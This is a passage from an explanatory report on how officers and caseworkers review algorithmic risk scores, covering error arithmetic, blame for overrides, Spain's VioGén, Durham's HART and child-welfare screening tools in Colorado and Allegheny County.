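*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

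This is lower than *e* only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 10% of them. Two officers review the answers. Each wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers, but one corrects 60% of the errors and the other corrects 30%.

| | Officer who corrects 60% | Officer who corrects 30% |
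|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 30 |
| Errors left in place | 40 | 70 |
| Correct outputs spoiled (5% of 900) | 45 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 115 |

The officer who corrects 30% of the tool's errors has found 30 real mistakes and could describe each of them to an inquiry, yet the agency would have made fewer errors without the review. With these figures, an officer has to correct more than 45% of the tool's errors for the review to reduce errors overall.

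For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of an officer's overrides must be right. The better officer overrides the tool 105 times and is right 60 times (57%), while the other overrides it 75 times and is right 30 times (40%). An agency that knew only how often each officer overrode the tool could not tell which of them was helping.

Review also gets harder to justify as tools improve. A tool that is wrong in 10% of cases produces nine correct outputs for every error, so review reduces errors only if the officer's correction rate is more than nine times the spoiling rate. At an error rate of 2%, it must be more than 49 times the spoiling rate. An officer with no relevant information, who therefore overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than half the time.

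*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, though the participants were not officers with case files. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. That means they overrode about 28% of the correct advice and about 39% of the wrong advice. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, overriding raised the error rate from 25% to about 36%.

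The same experiment shows why the share of mistakes people catch is a poor measure on its own, because it would have favoured the interface that led to more errors overall. Participants overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice with one version of the interface and only 35.4% with another. But they accepted more of the correct advice with the second version (77.4% against 67.8%), and on the same assumption about overrides, their overall error rate was lower, about 33% against 38%.

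Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, treats review as worthwhile only if the fall in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of reviewing a case. The better officer in the example removes 15 errors by reviewing 1,000 cases, so the loss from an error would have to be more than about 67 times the cost of a review. That seems plausible for a wrongful detention, but less so for an unnecessary leaflet.

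### What an error count leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the tool raised 1,900 false flags and missed 100 people, for a total of 2,000 errors. An officer who dismissed all 2,300 flags without reading them would reduce the total to 500. The formula would score this as a large improvement, even though the agency would now miss all 500 people to whom the outcome happens. If the agency considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false flag, the weighted total is 2,900 for the tool and 5,000 for the officer. That factor of ten cannot be derived from data. Someone has to decide how many people it is acceptable to supervise needlessly to protect one victim, and that decision should not be left to each officer.

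The total number of errors also doesn't show whom they affect. An officer could reduce errors from 100 to 85 while shifting most of the remaining false positives onto one ethnic group.

Other reasons for human review have little to do with accuracy. Although Green has doubts about oversight, he accepts that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and warns that automated decisions often deny people notice and a meaningful chance to object. The Dutch parents asked what they had done wrong and went years without an answer. Officials owed them a hearing and an explanation even if the explanation changed nothing, but the formula does not count the value of such a hearing.

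### Why overriding downward is risky for the officer

The formula also leaves out how an error affects the officer. Suppose a tool puts a man in the high band and the officer accepts the rating. If the man stays out of trouble, nobody can show that the strict supervision was unnecessary, because it may have kept him out of trouble. If he hurts someone, the officer at least took the cautious course. A downward override that ends well attracts no attention, but if serious harm follows one, the file shows that the officer lowered a rating that would have meant closer supervision.

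Good judgement does not remove this danger. Suppose that over several years an officer lowers the ratings of 100 people in the CSRP's high band, and judges so well that each person's true risk of a sanction for a serious offence within two years is only 1.5%, about the caseload average. If their risks are independent, there is still a 78% chance that at least one of them will receive such a sanction. An officer who makes sound downward overrides for long enough should expect to face an inquiry about one of them.

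An upward override is safer for the officer because the burden falls on the person under supervision and on others who needed the specialist's time. Officers therefore have a personal reason to raise ratings more readily than they lower them, regardless of the facts of the case.

Fear of blame may not make decisions less accurate overall. It leaves more false positives in place, but it also stops officers from dismissing correct flags. In Guay and Parent's study of clinicians, downward overrides did more damage than upward ones, so some reluctance to make them might have helped. Sterz and colleagues similarly say that accountability can make reviewers more attentive but can also deter them from overrides they doubt they could explain. The unfairness is clearer, because a person wrongly flagged by the tool depends on an officer who has good evidence in that person's favour but risks blame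 by acting on it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

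One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the pumps that would have replaced the water. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank, and managers had tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled.

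Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six known massive overdoses in the 1980s after technicians entered commands too quickly. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software, where the technicians could not have seen it. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to be blamed when a failure is sudden and public, when they could see that something was wrong, and when the system worked as its designers intended.

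By those criteria, the two kinds of error an advisory risk tool makes should have different consequences. False positives usually come to light slowly and in large numbers, as with the Therac-25. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the harm built up over years and eventually brought down the government, so blame extended beyond the civil servants who had reviewed the flags. A false negative is more like Three Mile Island. If a man under supervision kills someone, the story is in the news that evening, and the officer who had his file can be named.

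The tool may have worked as its designers intended. If the man's score was 2%, his offence does not show that the score was wrong, because about two in every hundred people with an accurate score of 2% will commit a serious offence. An inquiry looking for a mistake in this one case therefore has little to examine except the officer's decision.

Elish's evidence cannot confirm this prediction. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea rather than measure how often it happens, and she focuses on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States. None of her main cases involves a risk score. A proper test would compare inquiries into serious offences by people a tool had rated low-risk with inquiries into cases where it had wrongly flagged someone, and record whom each inquiry blamed.

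The term can also become an excuse. Suppose two officers each approve a low rating for a man whose file contains a clear warning, and each man then commits a serious assault. One officer had an hour to read the file and never opened it. The other had 60 cases to decide that day. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The first officer had all three and deserves the blame. The second lacked epistemic access, because nobody could read that many files in a day. If a manager set that workload knowing what it would do to the reviews, and could have reduced it, the manager is responsible for the missed warning.

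## How do police officers use risk scores?

Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén since 2007 to rate the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. The rating determines how much police protection a woman gets. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used a tool called HART to forecast whether people in its custody would reoffend. Officers made the final decision in both places, but their powers were very different.

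### From questionnaire to protection

When a woman reports an assault in Spain, an officer, never the woman herself, fills in a risk form before she leaves the station. The interior ministry's security department issued the current rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). Under these rules, the officer must check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and mark each indicator yes, no or not known. The officer can redo the form as information comes in, for up to 72 hours, until the file goes to court.

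VioGén adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes a version with 35 indicators. These include weapons, death threats, the man's jealousy or suicidal behaviour, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. On VPR4.0, an earlier version, scores ran from 0 to about 68 in practice. Scores above 21.9 were rated medium, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme. The formula does not learn from new cases. San Martín Segura's *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (2023) describes it as a set of fixed statistical rules in digital form, which counts as AI only in the loosest sense.

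Eticas reports that the designers had three aims when they set those cut-offs. They wanted few missed cases at the bottom of the scale, even if that meant more false positives, and they wanted most of the serious cases to fall in the upper levels. They also wanted the number of women at each level to be in proportion to the resources available for protecting them, so police capacity shaped the ratings before officers saw them.

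Each level adds compulsory measures to those for the levels below. The case counts in this table are official figures for 31 October 2026 and come from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

| Level | Active cases | Next reassessment | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person as resources allow |
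| Medium | 16,405 | Within 30 days | Personal interview; occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school |
| High | 1,026 | Within 7 days | Frequent random surveillance of the man; request to prosecutors for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | 20 | Within 72 hours | Permanent police protection in person |

The difference between a low and a medium rating matters most, because at low risk the police mainly give information and keep in touch. If a unit is too short-staffed to carry out a measure, the officer must tell someone who can assign more people and must record the problem in VioGén. Officially, then, a shortage should not change the rating.

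### Officers can only raise the level

At the end of each assessment, a Spanish police officer who has evidence that the form does not cover may raise the risk level. Nobody may lower it, even if the officer thinks it is too high. It can fall only if a later periodic reassessment produces a lower result.

The size of those two groups is known for VPR4.0. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)*, a study by López-Ossorio, Loinaz and González-Álvarez (2019), analysed 7,147 complaints. López-Ossorio, a psychologist at the interior ministry, helped to create VioGén. Police recorded further violence in 14.3% of the cases, more than half of it within three months. At the cut-off the researchers used, the form flagged 79% of those cases and correctly cleared 35% of the rest. Scaled to 1,000 complaints, that gives:

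| | Further violence | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 557 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| Total | 143 | 857 | 1,000 |

The AUC was 0.62, below the average of 0.67 for police tools. An earlier study by López-Ossorio's team had put it between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Police protection also makes all these figures harder to interpret, because if patrols stop an attack, the woman's high rating looks like a false positive.

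If officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, they can look for the 30 women the form missed but must accept the 557 it flagged unnecessarily. An unnecessary measure is a small burden when it is a phone call, but a much larger one at the higher levels, where police follow a man's movements.

The rule also protects Spanish officers from blame for lowering the tool's rating, though they can still be blamed for failing to raise it.

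### Where the 95% figure comes from

Almost every account of VioGén mentions that officers keep the tool's rating in about 95% of cases. Eticas attributes the figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch attributes it to "a 2014 study". Ten years later, Spanish officials told the New York Times that police accept the scores about 95% of the time (investigation reprinted in The Star).

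Officers' habits may have stayed the same for a decade, or the officials may have been repeating the old number. The officials gave no breakdown by risk level, region or year. The 2014 study also predates VPR4.0, which researchers developed from cases reported in late 2015, and police have had two major redesigns since, so the study provides little evidence about how officers treat the ratings they get today.

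Eticas writes at one point that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, but the 95% refers to cases. All officers might occasionally override the score, or a few might do so often while most never do, and those two situations would call for different remedies.

Even if the 95% agreement rate were current and accurate, it would not prove that officers rubber-stamp the ratings. In the 1,000 complaints above, a perfect officer would raise the ratings of exactly the 30 women the form missed. The rules would not let her change the 557 false flags, so she would agree with VioGén in 97% of cases, more often than real officers do. A careless officer who raised the ratings of 50 of the 330 unflagged women at random would catch only four or five of the 30, but his 95% agreement rate would make him look more independent than the perfect officer.

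The rate may also miss some corrections. An officer who thinks the result is too low can go back and change a "not known" to a "yes". Depending on the counting method in the 2014 study, the corrected rating could then count as unchanged. An officer who wanted a lower level could also get round the rules by changing answers.

Eticas cites a 2020 observation by Estévez Mendoza that officers relied more on the automatic result as the Covid-19 pandemic added to their workload. This suggests a problem, since extra work gives an officer no reason to think that the tool has improved. Eticas gives no numbers for the change.

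Better evidence would have to come from the files and the system's logs:

- **Blind second readings.** Experienced assessors would read a random sample of files without seeing the final level. If they often found warnings that the officer had left out of account, the agreement was not the product of review.
- **What happened next.** Analysts would compare women whose ratings officers raised with women who had similar scores and no change. More violence in the first group would suggest that officers know something the form does not, although the extra protection would hide part of the difference.
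- **The work behind each form.** Logs could show how long the officer took, whom the police interviewed, how many answers stayed "not known" and which answers changed after the first result.
- **Busy and quiet periods.** If the same officers override less when more cases arrive, and the cases are otherwise similar, workload is the likely reason.

The same evidence would help a court applying the SCHUFA test of how strongly a decision draws on a score.

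### A low rating that nobody changed

Lobna Hemid's case shows how an officer can make a mistake by accepting the tool's rating. In January 2022, near Madrid, her husband beat her with a piece of a broken wooden shoe rack. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer worked through VioGén's 35 questions, the tool rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

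Hemid's neighbours told the New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Police had not spoken to staff at her children's school either, who said they had noticed signs of trouble. A police report recorded that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. The police have not released her completed form, so outsiders can't tell whether better answers would have raised the score. But an officer who had talked to the neighbours would have had other information to weigh against the score.

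A low rating also influences later decisions. Hemid got a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it, according to her family and friends. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police would do nothing because of the low score. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately.

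Some women can't give the officer the information needed for the form. Luz, from a village in southern Spain, said police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything, and knew some of them personally. Her rating rose to extreme after she began working with a specialist lawyer. The formula may have been the same throughout, but the information changed, and getting that information takes time and training. One police union says that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

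### What the audit and the homicide count can show

Eticas began its audit in 2021, after the interior ministry welcomed its offer of a free, confidential audit but never acted on it. Eticas had no access to the ministry's data, so it used a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners, and interviews it arranged with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of survivors.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports in its summary of findings that more than 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the questionnaire and only 35% had been told their risk level. It also reports that, among women who were killed, those without children had systematically received lower scores than those with children. The interviews are useful for finding out what goes wrong in the police station, but the percentages may not hold for everyone who reports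 abuse, because women in touch with a survivors' group may not be typical.

Some of the audit's larger claims go beyond its evidence. Its summary states that only 3% of victims receive a rating of medium or above, but official figures in the audit put the share at almost 13% of active cases in 2021. The summary also claims that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" ratings as funding allows, so that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. Resources did influence the cut-offs, but these are fixed. A budget cut can't change a woman's score unless the designers revise the form, though it can change how many patrols she gets.

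The ministry refused to disclose the ratings of the 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, so New York Times reporters went through a judicial agency's reports, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave ratings for 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

The ministry replied that such a count gives an inaccurate picture of the tool, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner. It added that homicide is too rare to predict well, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims had been killed after an assessment. Repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%.

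Killings are rare, which is a good reason not to expect the tool to have picked out these women. Most women in the system have low ratings, so a large share of any group of victims will too, which helps explain the 55 who were rated negligible or low. In 2024 about 83% of active cases had those ratings, compared with 56% of the women in the count. On those figures, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. This estimate is rough because it compares 2024's caseload with deaths spread over many years, and protection may have saved some of the women with higher ratings. Still, the ratings do seem to be related to the risk of being killed.

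Roughly 76,000 active cases were at the two lowest risk levels when the newspaper did its count, and very few of those women were going to be killed. To find those few, an officer would have had to notice specific warnings in individual files. For example, Eva Jaular's former boyfriend had stuck a knife into a sofa cushion beside her and remarked on how well it went in. VioGén rated her as low risk, and six weeks after the threat he killed her and their baby daughter.

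The ministry's other defence, that repeat attacks have fallen, is weaker. VioGén may have contributed, but Spain also passed a major law on violence against women in 2004 and built services around it. A fair test would need a comparison group without the tool, which Eticas notes would raise legal and ethical problems. Officers can learn more about what "low" means from figures on non-fatal violence, which show that 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible reported being harmed again.

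### The redesign of 2025 and the next protocol

The 2025 rules abolished the negligible level, so the lowest level is now low. The Spanish name for negligible, *no apreciado*, means that police had detected no risk, but the security department acknowledged that some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. Police must also tell each woman her level, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces, which addresses one of the problems Eticas had found.

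The new labels alone did not move many women into the levels that bring closer protection. In October 2026, about 84% of active cases were rated low, almost the same share as were rated negligible or low in 2024. An officer or judge is less likely to mistake "low" than "negligible" for no risk, but a woman who would once have been rated negligible still gets little more than advice and contact.

Since 2019 VioGén has also calculated the risk of homicide separately. This calculation can automatically raise a case's risk level and can mark the case as "of special relevance" for judges and prosecutors. Elia reports 14,037 such cases in October 2026. Only 1,046 active cases were at high or extreme risk, so if the marked cases are active, more than 90% of them must be at low or medium. An officer who looked only at the risk level would miss the tool's warning that the violence could become lethal.

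The special mark comes with a recommendation that the courts carry out a further assessment, which also depends on people. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist, although a specialist prosecutor called the new VioGén a "good" tool.

On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced another revision of the police assessment, with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad" y no una* (2026). Borraz (2026) explains in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén tras analizar decenas* that the ministry drew up the new risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have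 to put them into practice. In 2022 Eticas complained that the form gave too little weight to psychological and other non-physical violence. Once the form asks about digital harassment, an officer will no longer need an override to take it into account, but someone will still have to get the woman to talk about it.

### HART's forecasts and their built-in caution

The University of Cambridge developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Durham Constabulary. Unlike VioGén, it did not use a weighted sum. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) describes the tool, which forecast whether a person in custody would commit a serious offence (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk) over the next two years. Durham used the forecasts to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered people at moderate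 risk a way to avoid prosecution. Someone wrongly rated high risk could lose that chance.

HART was a random forest, a machine-learning model made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as their age or how recently police last arrested them, until it reaches a forecast. The computer builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and chooses each question from a random selection of factors, so the trees make different mistakes. The model then gives the forecast that the most trees reached. HART had 509 trees and 34 predictors, most of them about criminal history, and was trained on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. An officer could see the forecast but had no practical way to work through all the trees and find out what had produced it.

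HART's designers deliberately made it over-predict so that it would miss fewer serious offenders. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one branch of a decision tree contains 100 past cases, and 20 of those people went on to commit a serious offence. If all errors count equally, the tree should not forecast "high" for that branch, because it would be wrong 80 times out of 100. But if missing a serious offender counts as five false alarms, the 20 misses count as 100 false alarms, which is worse than the 80 that a "high" forecast would produce. The tree therefore forecasts "high" for everyone on that branch, although four in five of them will not commit a serious offence.

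HART leaned towards "high" as a margin of caution, so a custody officer who was unsure and rounded up to be safe added a second margin. To review its forecasts sensibly, officers had to know about this lean and be willing to lower a rating when the person's circumstances supported it, but fear of blame discourages them from doing so.

### How HART compared with custody officers

Durham's pilot set the model's forecasts against those of its custody officers:

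| | HART | Custody officers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate overall | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Accurate for people police later held for serious offences | 89.8% | 81.2% |

Overall, the two were almost equally accurate. Each was wrong in nearly half of all cases, but still did better than random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time with three possible forecasts.

HART's advantage was in the cases that worried the force most. It misclassified 10.2% of the people who later committed serious offences, while the officers misclassified 18.8%. Some of that advantage probably came from HART's deliberate caution, so a fair comparison would also need to show how many other people HART and the officers each rated too high. However, HART's caution did not lower its overall accuracy, which counts in its favour.

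The pilot compared HART with unaided officers, not with officers who used its advice, so it could not show whether that advice was useful.

Much higher figures have circulated more widely. In 2017 the BBC reported that 98% of HART's low-risk forecasts and 88% of its high-risk forecasts had proved accurate. These percentages leave out everyone with a moderate forecast. They are also shares of the people given each forecast, whereas the pilot's 89.8% is based on what HART had forecast for people who went on to commit serious offences. And they appear to count only the most extreme errors, in which a person rated low commits a serious offence or a person rated high commits no offence at all.

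These invented figures for 1,000 people show how far apart the measures can be:

| Forecast | No offence | Less serious offence | Serious offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 210 | 84 | 6 | 300 |
| Moderate | 215 | 260 | 25 | 500 |
| High | 24 | 108 | 68 | 200 |

The model puts only 538 of the 1,000 people (53.8%) in the right category (210 + 260 + 68). Of the 300 people with a low forecast, 294 (98%) commit no serious offence. Of the 200 with a high forecast, 176 (88%) commit an offence of some kind, but only 68 (34%) commit a serious one, which is what "high" is supposed to predict. A custody officer who had heard that high-risk forecasts were 88% accurate would have had little reason to question one, even though about two-thirds of the high forecasts in this example would have been wrong.

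Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 or in 2021, depending on the source. The force attributed the decision to the resources needed to keep the model within ethical and legal standards. Even after it goes live, a model trained on arrests from 2008 to 2012 needs new checks as policing and offending change, and each change in the law or the data can require another review. Durham would have had to keep committing resources to this work for a model that, across all cases, had outperformed Durham's custody officers by 1.6 percentage points.

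## How do child-protection workers use risk scores?

American child-abuse hotlines receive more than four million calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and agencies cannot investigate them all. In some counties, the workers who decide which calls to investigate see a risk score. They can depart from the score in either direction, whereas Spanish police can only raise VioGén's rating.

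Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed child welfare workers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Small teams there discuss each report of suspected abuse or neglect, known as a referral, and either assign it for investigation or screen it out, which means taking no further action. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced its risk-scoring tool, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score.

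The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The model uses 460 predictors drawn from past child-welfare and public-benefit records, but nothing from the new report. Caseworkers learned this in a compulsory three-hour training session. Teams with access looked at the family's history, read the report, discussed it and reached a first view. They opened the score only after that, and were supposed to weigh it in their final decision.

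### Twelve minutes per referral

The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each referral, though some took one minute and others took 40. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on the first discussion. Most reports were ambiguous, for example because the caller had left out important details or because one parent had accused the other during a custody dispute.

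When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers said it "sounds about right" and moved on to the next referral. The researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with. This resembles selective adherence, in which people follow advice that fits their existing beliefs, except that the team had formed its belief a few minutes earlier.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". A team that was unsure about a complicated referral saw an 8 and reacted with "eh?". The screen also displayed the predicted percentages, but no team discussed them. Scores below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for a score of 20, so the 8 was fairly reassuring.

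Teams usually found reasons to discount scores that contradicted their judgment. Some of these reasons were good. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already investigated them. In four other cases, the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. Other reasons were guesswork. Caseworkers speculated that the tool gave too much weight to alcohol, and their discussions often overlooked that it did not use parents' criminal records. Some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials.

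The score changed only two decisions. One team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information, but took the child's unexplained cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. Another had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. Both teams moved towards intervention, which is safer for an official who fears blame.

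Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and final decisions. But the study had so few referrals that its estimate is compatible with ten extra points cutting the odds of an investigation by about 60% or raising them by almost 80%. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were watching, and the tool was new to them.

The recordings came from a larger randomised trial (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025). As Eiermann and colleagues summarise it, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The trial could not establish whether the score made children safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, attribute this partly to disruption from Covid-19 and partly to the trial's design. The county randomised teams by day, so a family reported again could move from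 the group without the score to the group with it.

### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that, at the time, one model estimated each child's chance of removal from home and another estimated the chance of a further referral. The tool converted both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and showed the call worker the highest score that any child in the referral received on either measure.

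A removal score of 18 or more for any child triggered a "mandatory" flag, but a worker could still screen out the referral if a supervisor approved. Workers also knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller analysis by the same three researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), covers 10,946 referrals up to December 2017. The displayed score matched the one the researchers later calculated from the corrected data in only 22% of referrals. It was lower in about 53% and higher in 24%. Most of the differences were small, and some arose because the facts had changed since the call. But of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried a mandatory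 flag, 1,958 (69%) did not.

The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues test for automation bias on real cases. If workers had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct score was. Instead, among referrals displaying a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

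Workers took some account of the tool. After its introduction, the share they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among referrals that deserved a mandatory flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Fogliato and colleagues explain that the county's resources limit how many families it can investigate. A tool can therefore mainly change which families are investigated.

Whether the fault affected a family's score depended partly on what was in the family's records, so the families with understated scores may have been at greater risk for other reasons. The fuller analysis therefore controlled for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Compared with correctly scored families who had the same true score, families with understated scores had about 70% higher odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had nearly three times the odds of the county offering services or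 reopening an earlier case. The workers had apparently noticed a need that even the correct score would have understated.

The evidence on overstated scores is less reassuring. The fault wrongly put a mandatory flag on only 41 referrals. In the 2020 analysis, workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they resisted some of the errors. But when the later analysis compared the 41 with similar unflagged referrals, workers seemed more likely to investigate the flagged ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, the need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed to it.

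The errors in Allegheny were also unusually easy for workers to correct. The missing history was available on another screen, and many workers had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Noticing that a score has left out an earlier investigation is easier than judging which of two families with complete records will come to harm. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would have done as well. Checking the records also takes some of the time that a summary score is meant to save.

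### Racial and economic gaps

Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often the county investigated different groups. The last column shows simulated results for a county that investigates the same number of referrals but always chooses those with the highest displayed scores.

| Referrals | Investigated before the tool | Investigated with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
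| With no Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| From poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| From other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap in investigation rates was nine percentage points both before the tool was introduced and while workers used it, but would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. Workers kept the gap smaller by weighing factors other than the score, not by overriding the score more often for one racial group. Differences in scores between groups therefore had less effect on who was investigated.

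A smaller gap does not prove that workers treated families equally. Both before and after workers began using the tool, a referral with a Black child had about 50% higher odds of investigation than one without, given the same score and type of allegation. Following the score more closely might have reduced this difference between similar cases but widened the overall gap.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) interviewed caseworkers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They concluded that workers do reduce these disparities, which agrees with the simulation in Allegheny. Unlike decision records, interviews can reveal when workers deliberately compensate for what they see as a tool's flaws, although people may not remember their own reasons accurately.

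Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan concluded that the Allegheny tool narrowed racial gaps in investigations, case openings and removals. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap in investigations. Both studies relied on comparisons over time rather than random assignment, so the disagreement remains open. It does not extend to the separate question of whether workers with the score do better than the score alone.

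### A trial that counted injuries

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children and about 170 workers in another Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its score available or hidden, and kept the same assignment if the family was reported again. The score predicted removal from home within two years, with an AUC of 0.76. Teams of about five people did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

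The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions affect much less than they affect removals or case openings. Children in the group with scores available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a result just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

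For 11% of the children assigned to have a score available, a temporary fault kept workers from seeing it. Those children fared about the same as the comparison group, which is further evidence that the score itself made the difference.

Workers with the score chose different children to investigate, but on grounds other than the score. They did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children sent to them by teams with the score, compared with 6% for teams without it. Children screened out by teams with the score also had somewhat less harm afterwards than those screened out by teams without it, which suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who could safely be left alone.

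In their discussion notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time, such as a new situation or an earlier concern. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where workers wrote that something was unclear. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, which let workers think about what had changed. They cannot rule out that showing workers any number would have had some of the same effect.

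The trial's evidence on race is suggestive at best. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other children, while workers with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant joint result, which the authors traced to an error in their use of statistical software.

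### Effects that faded

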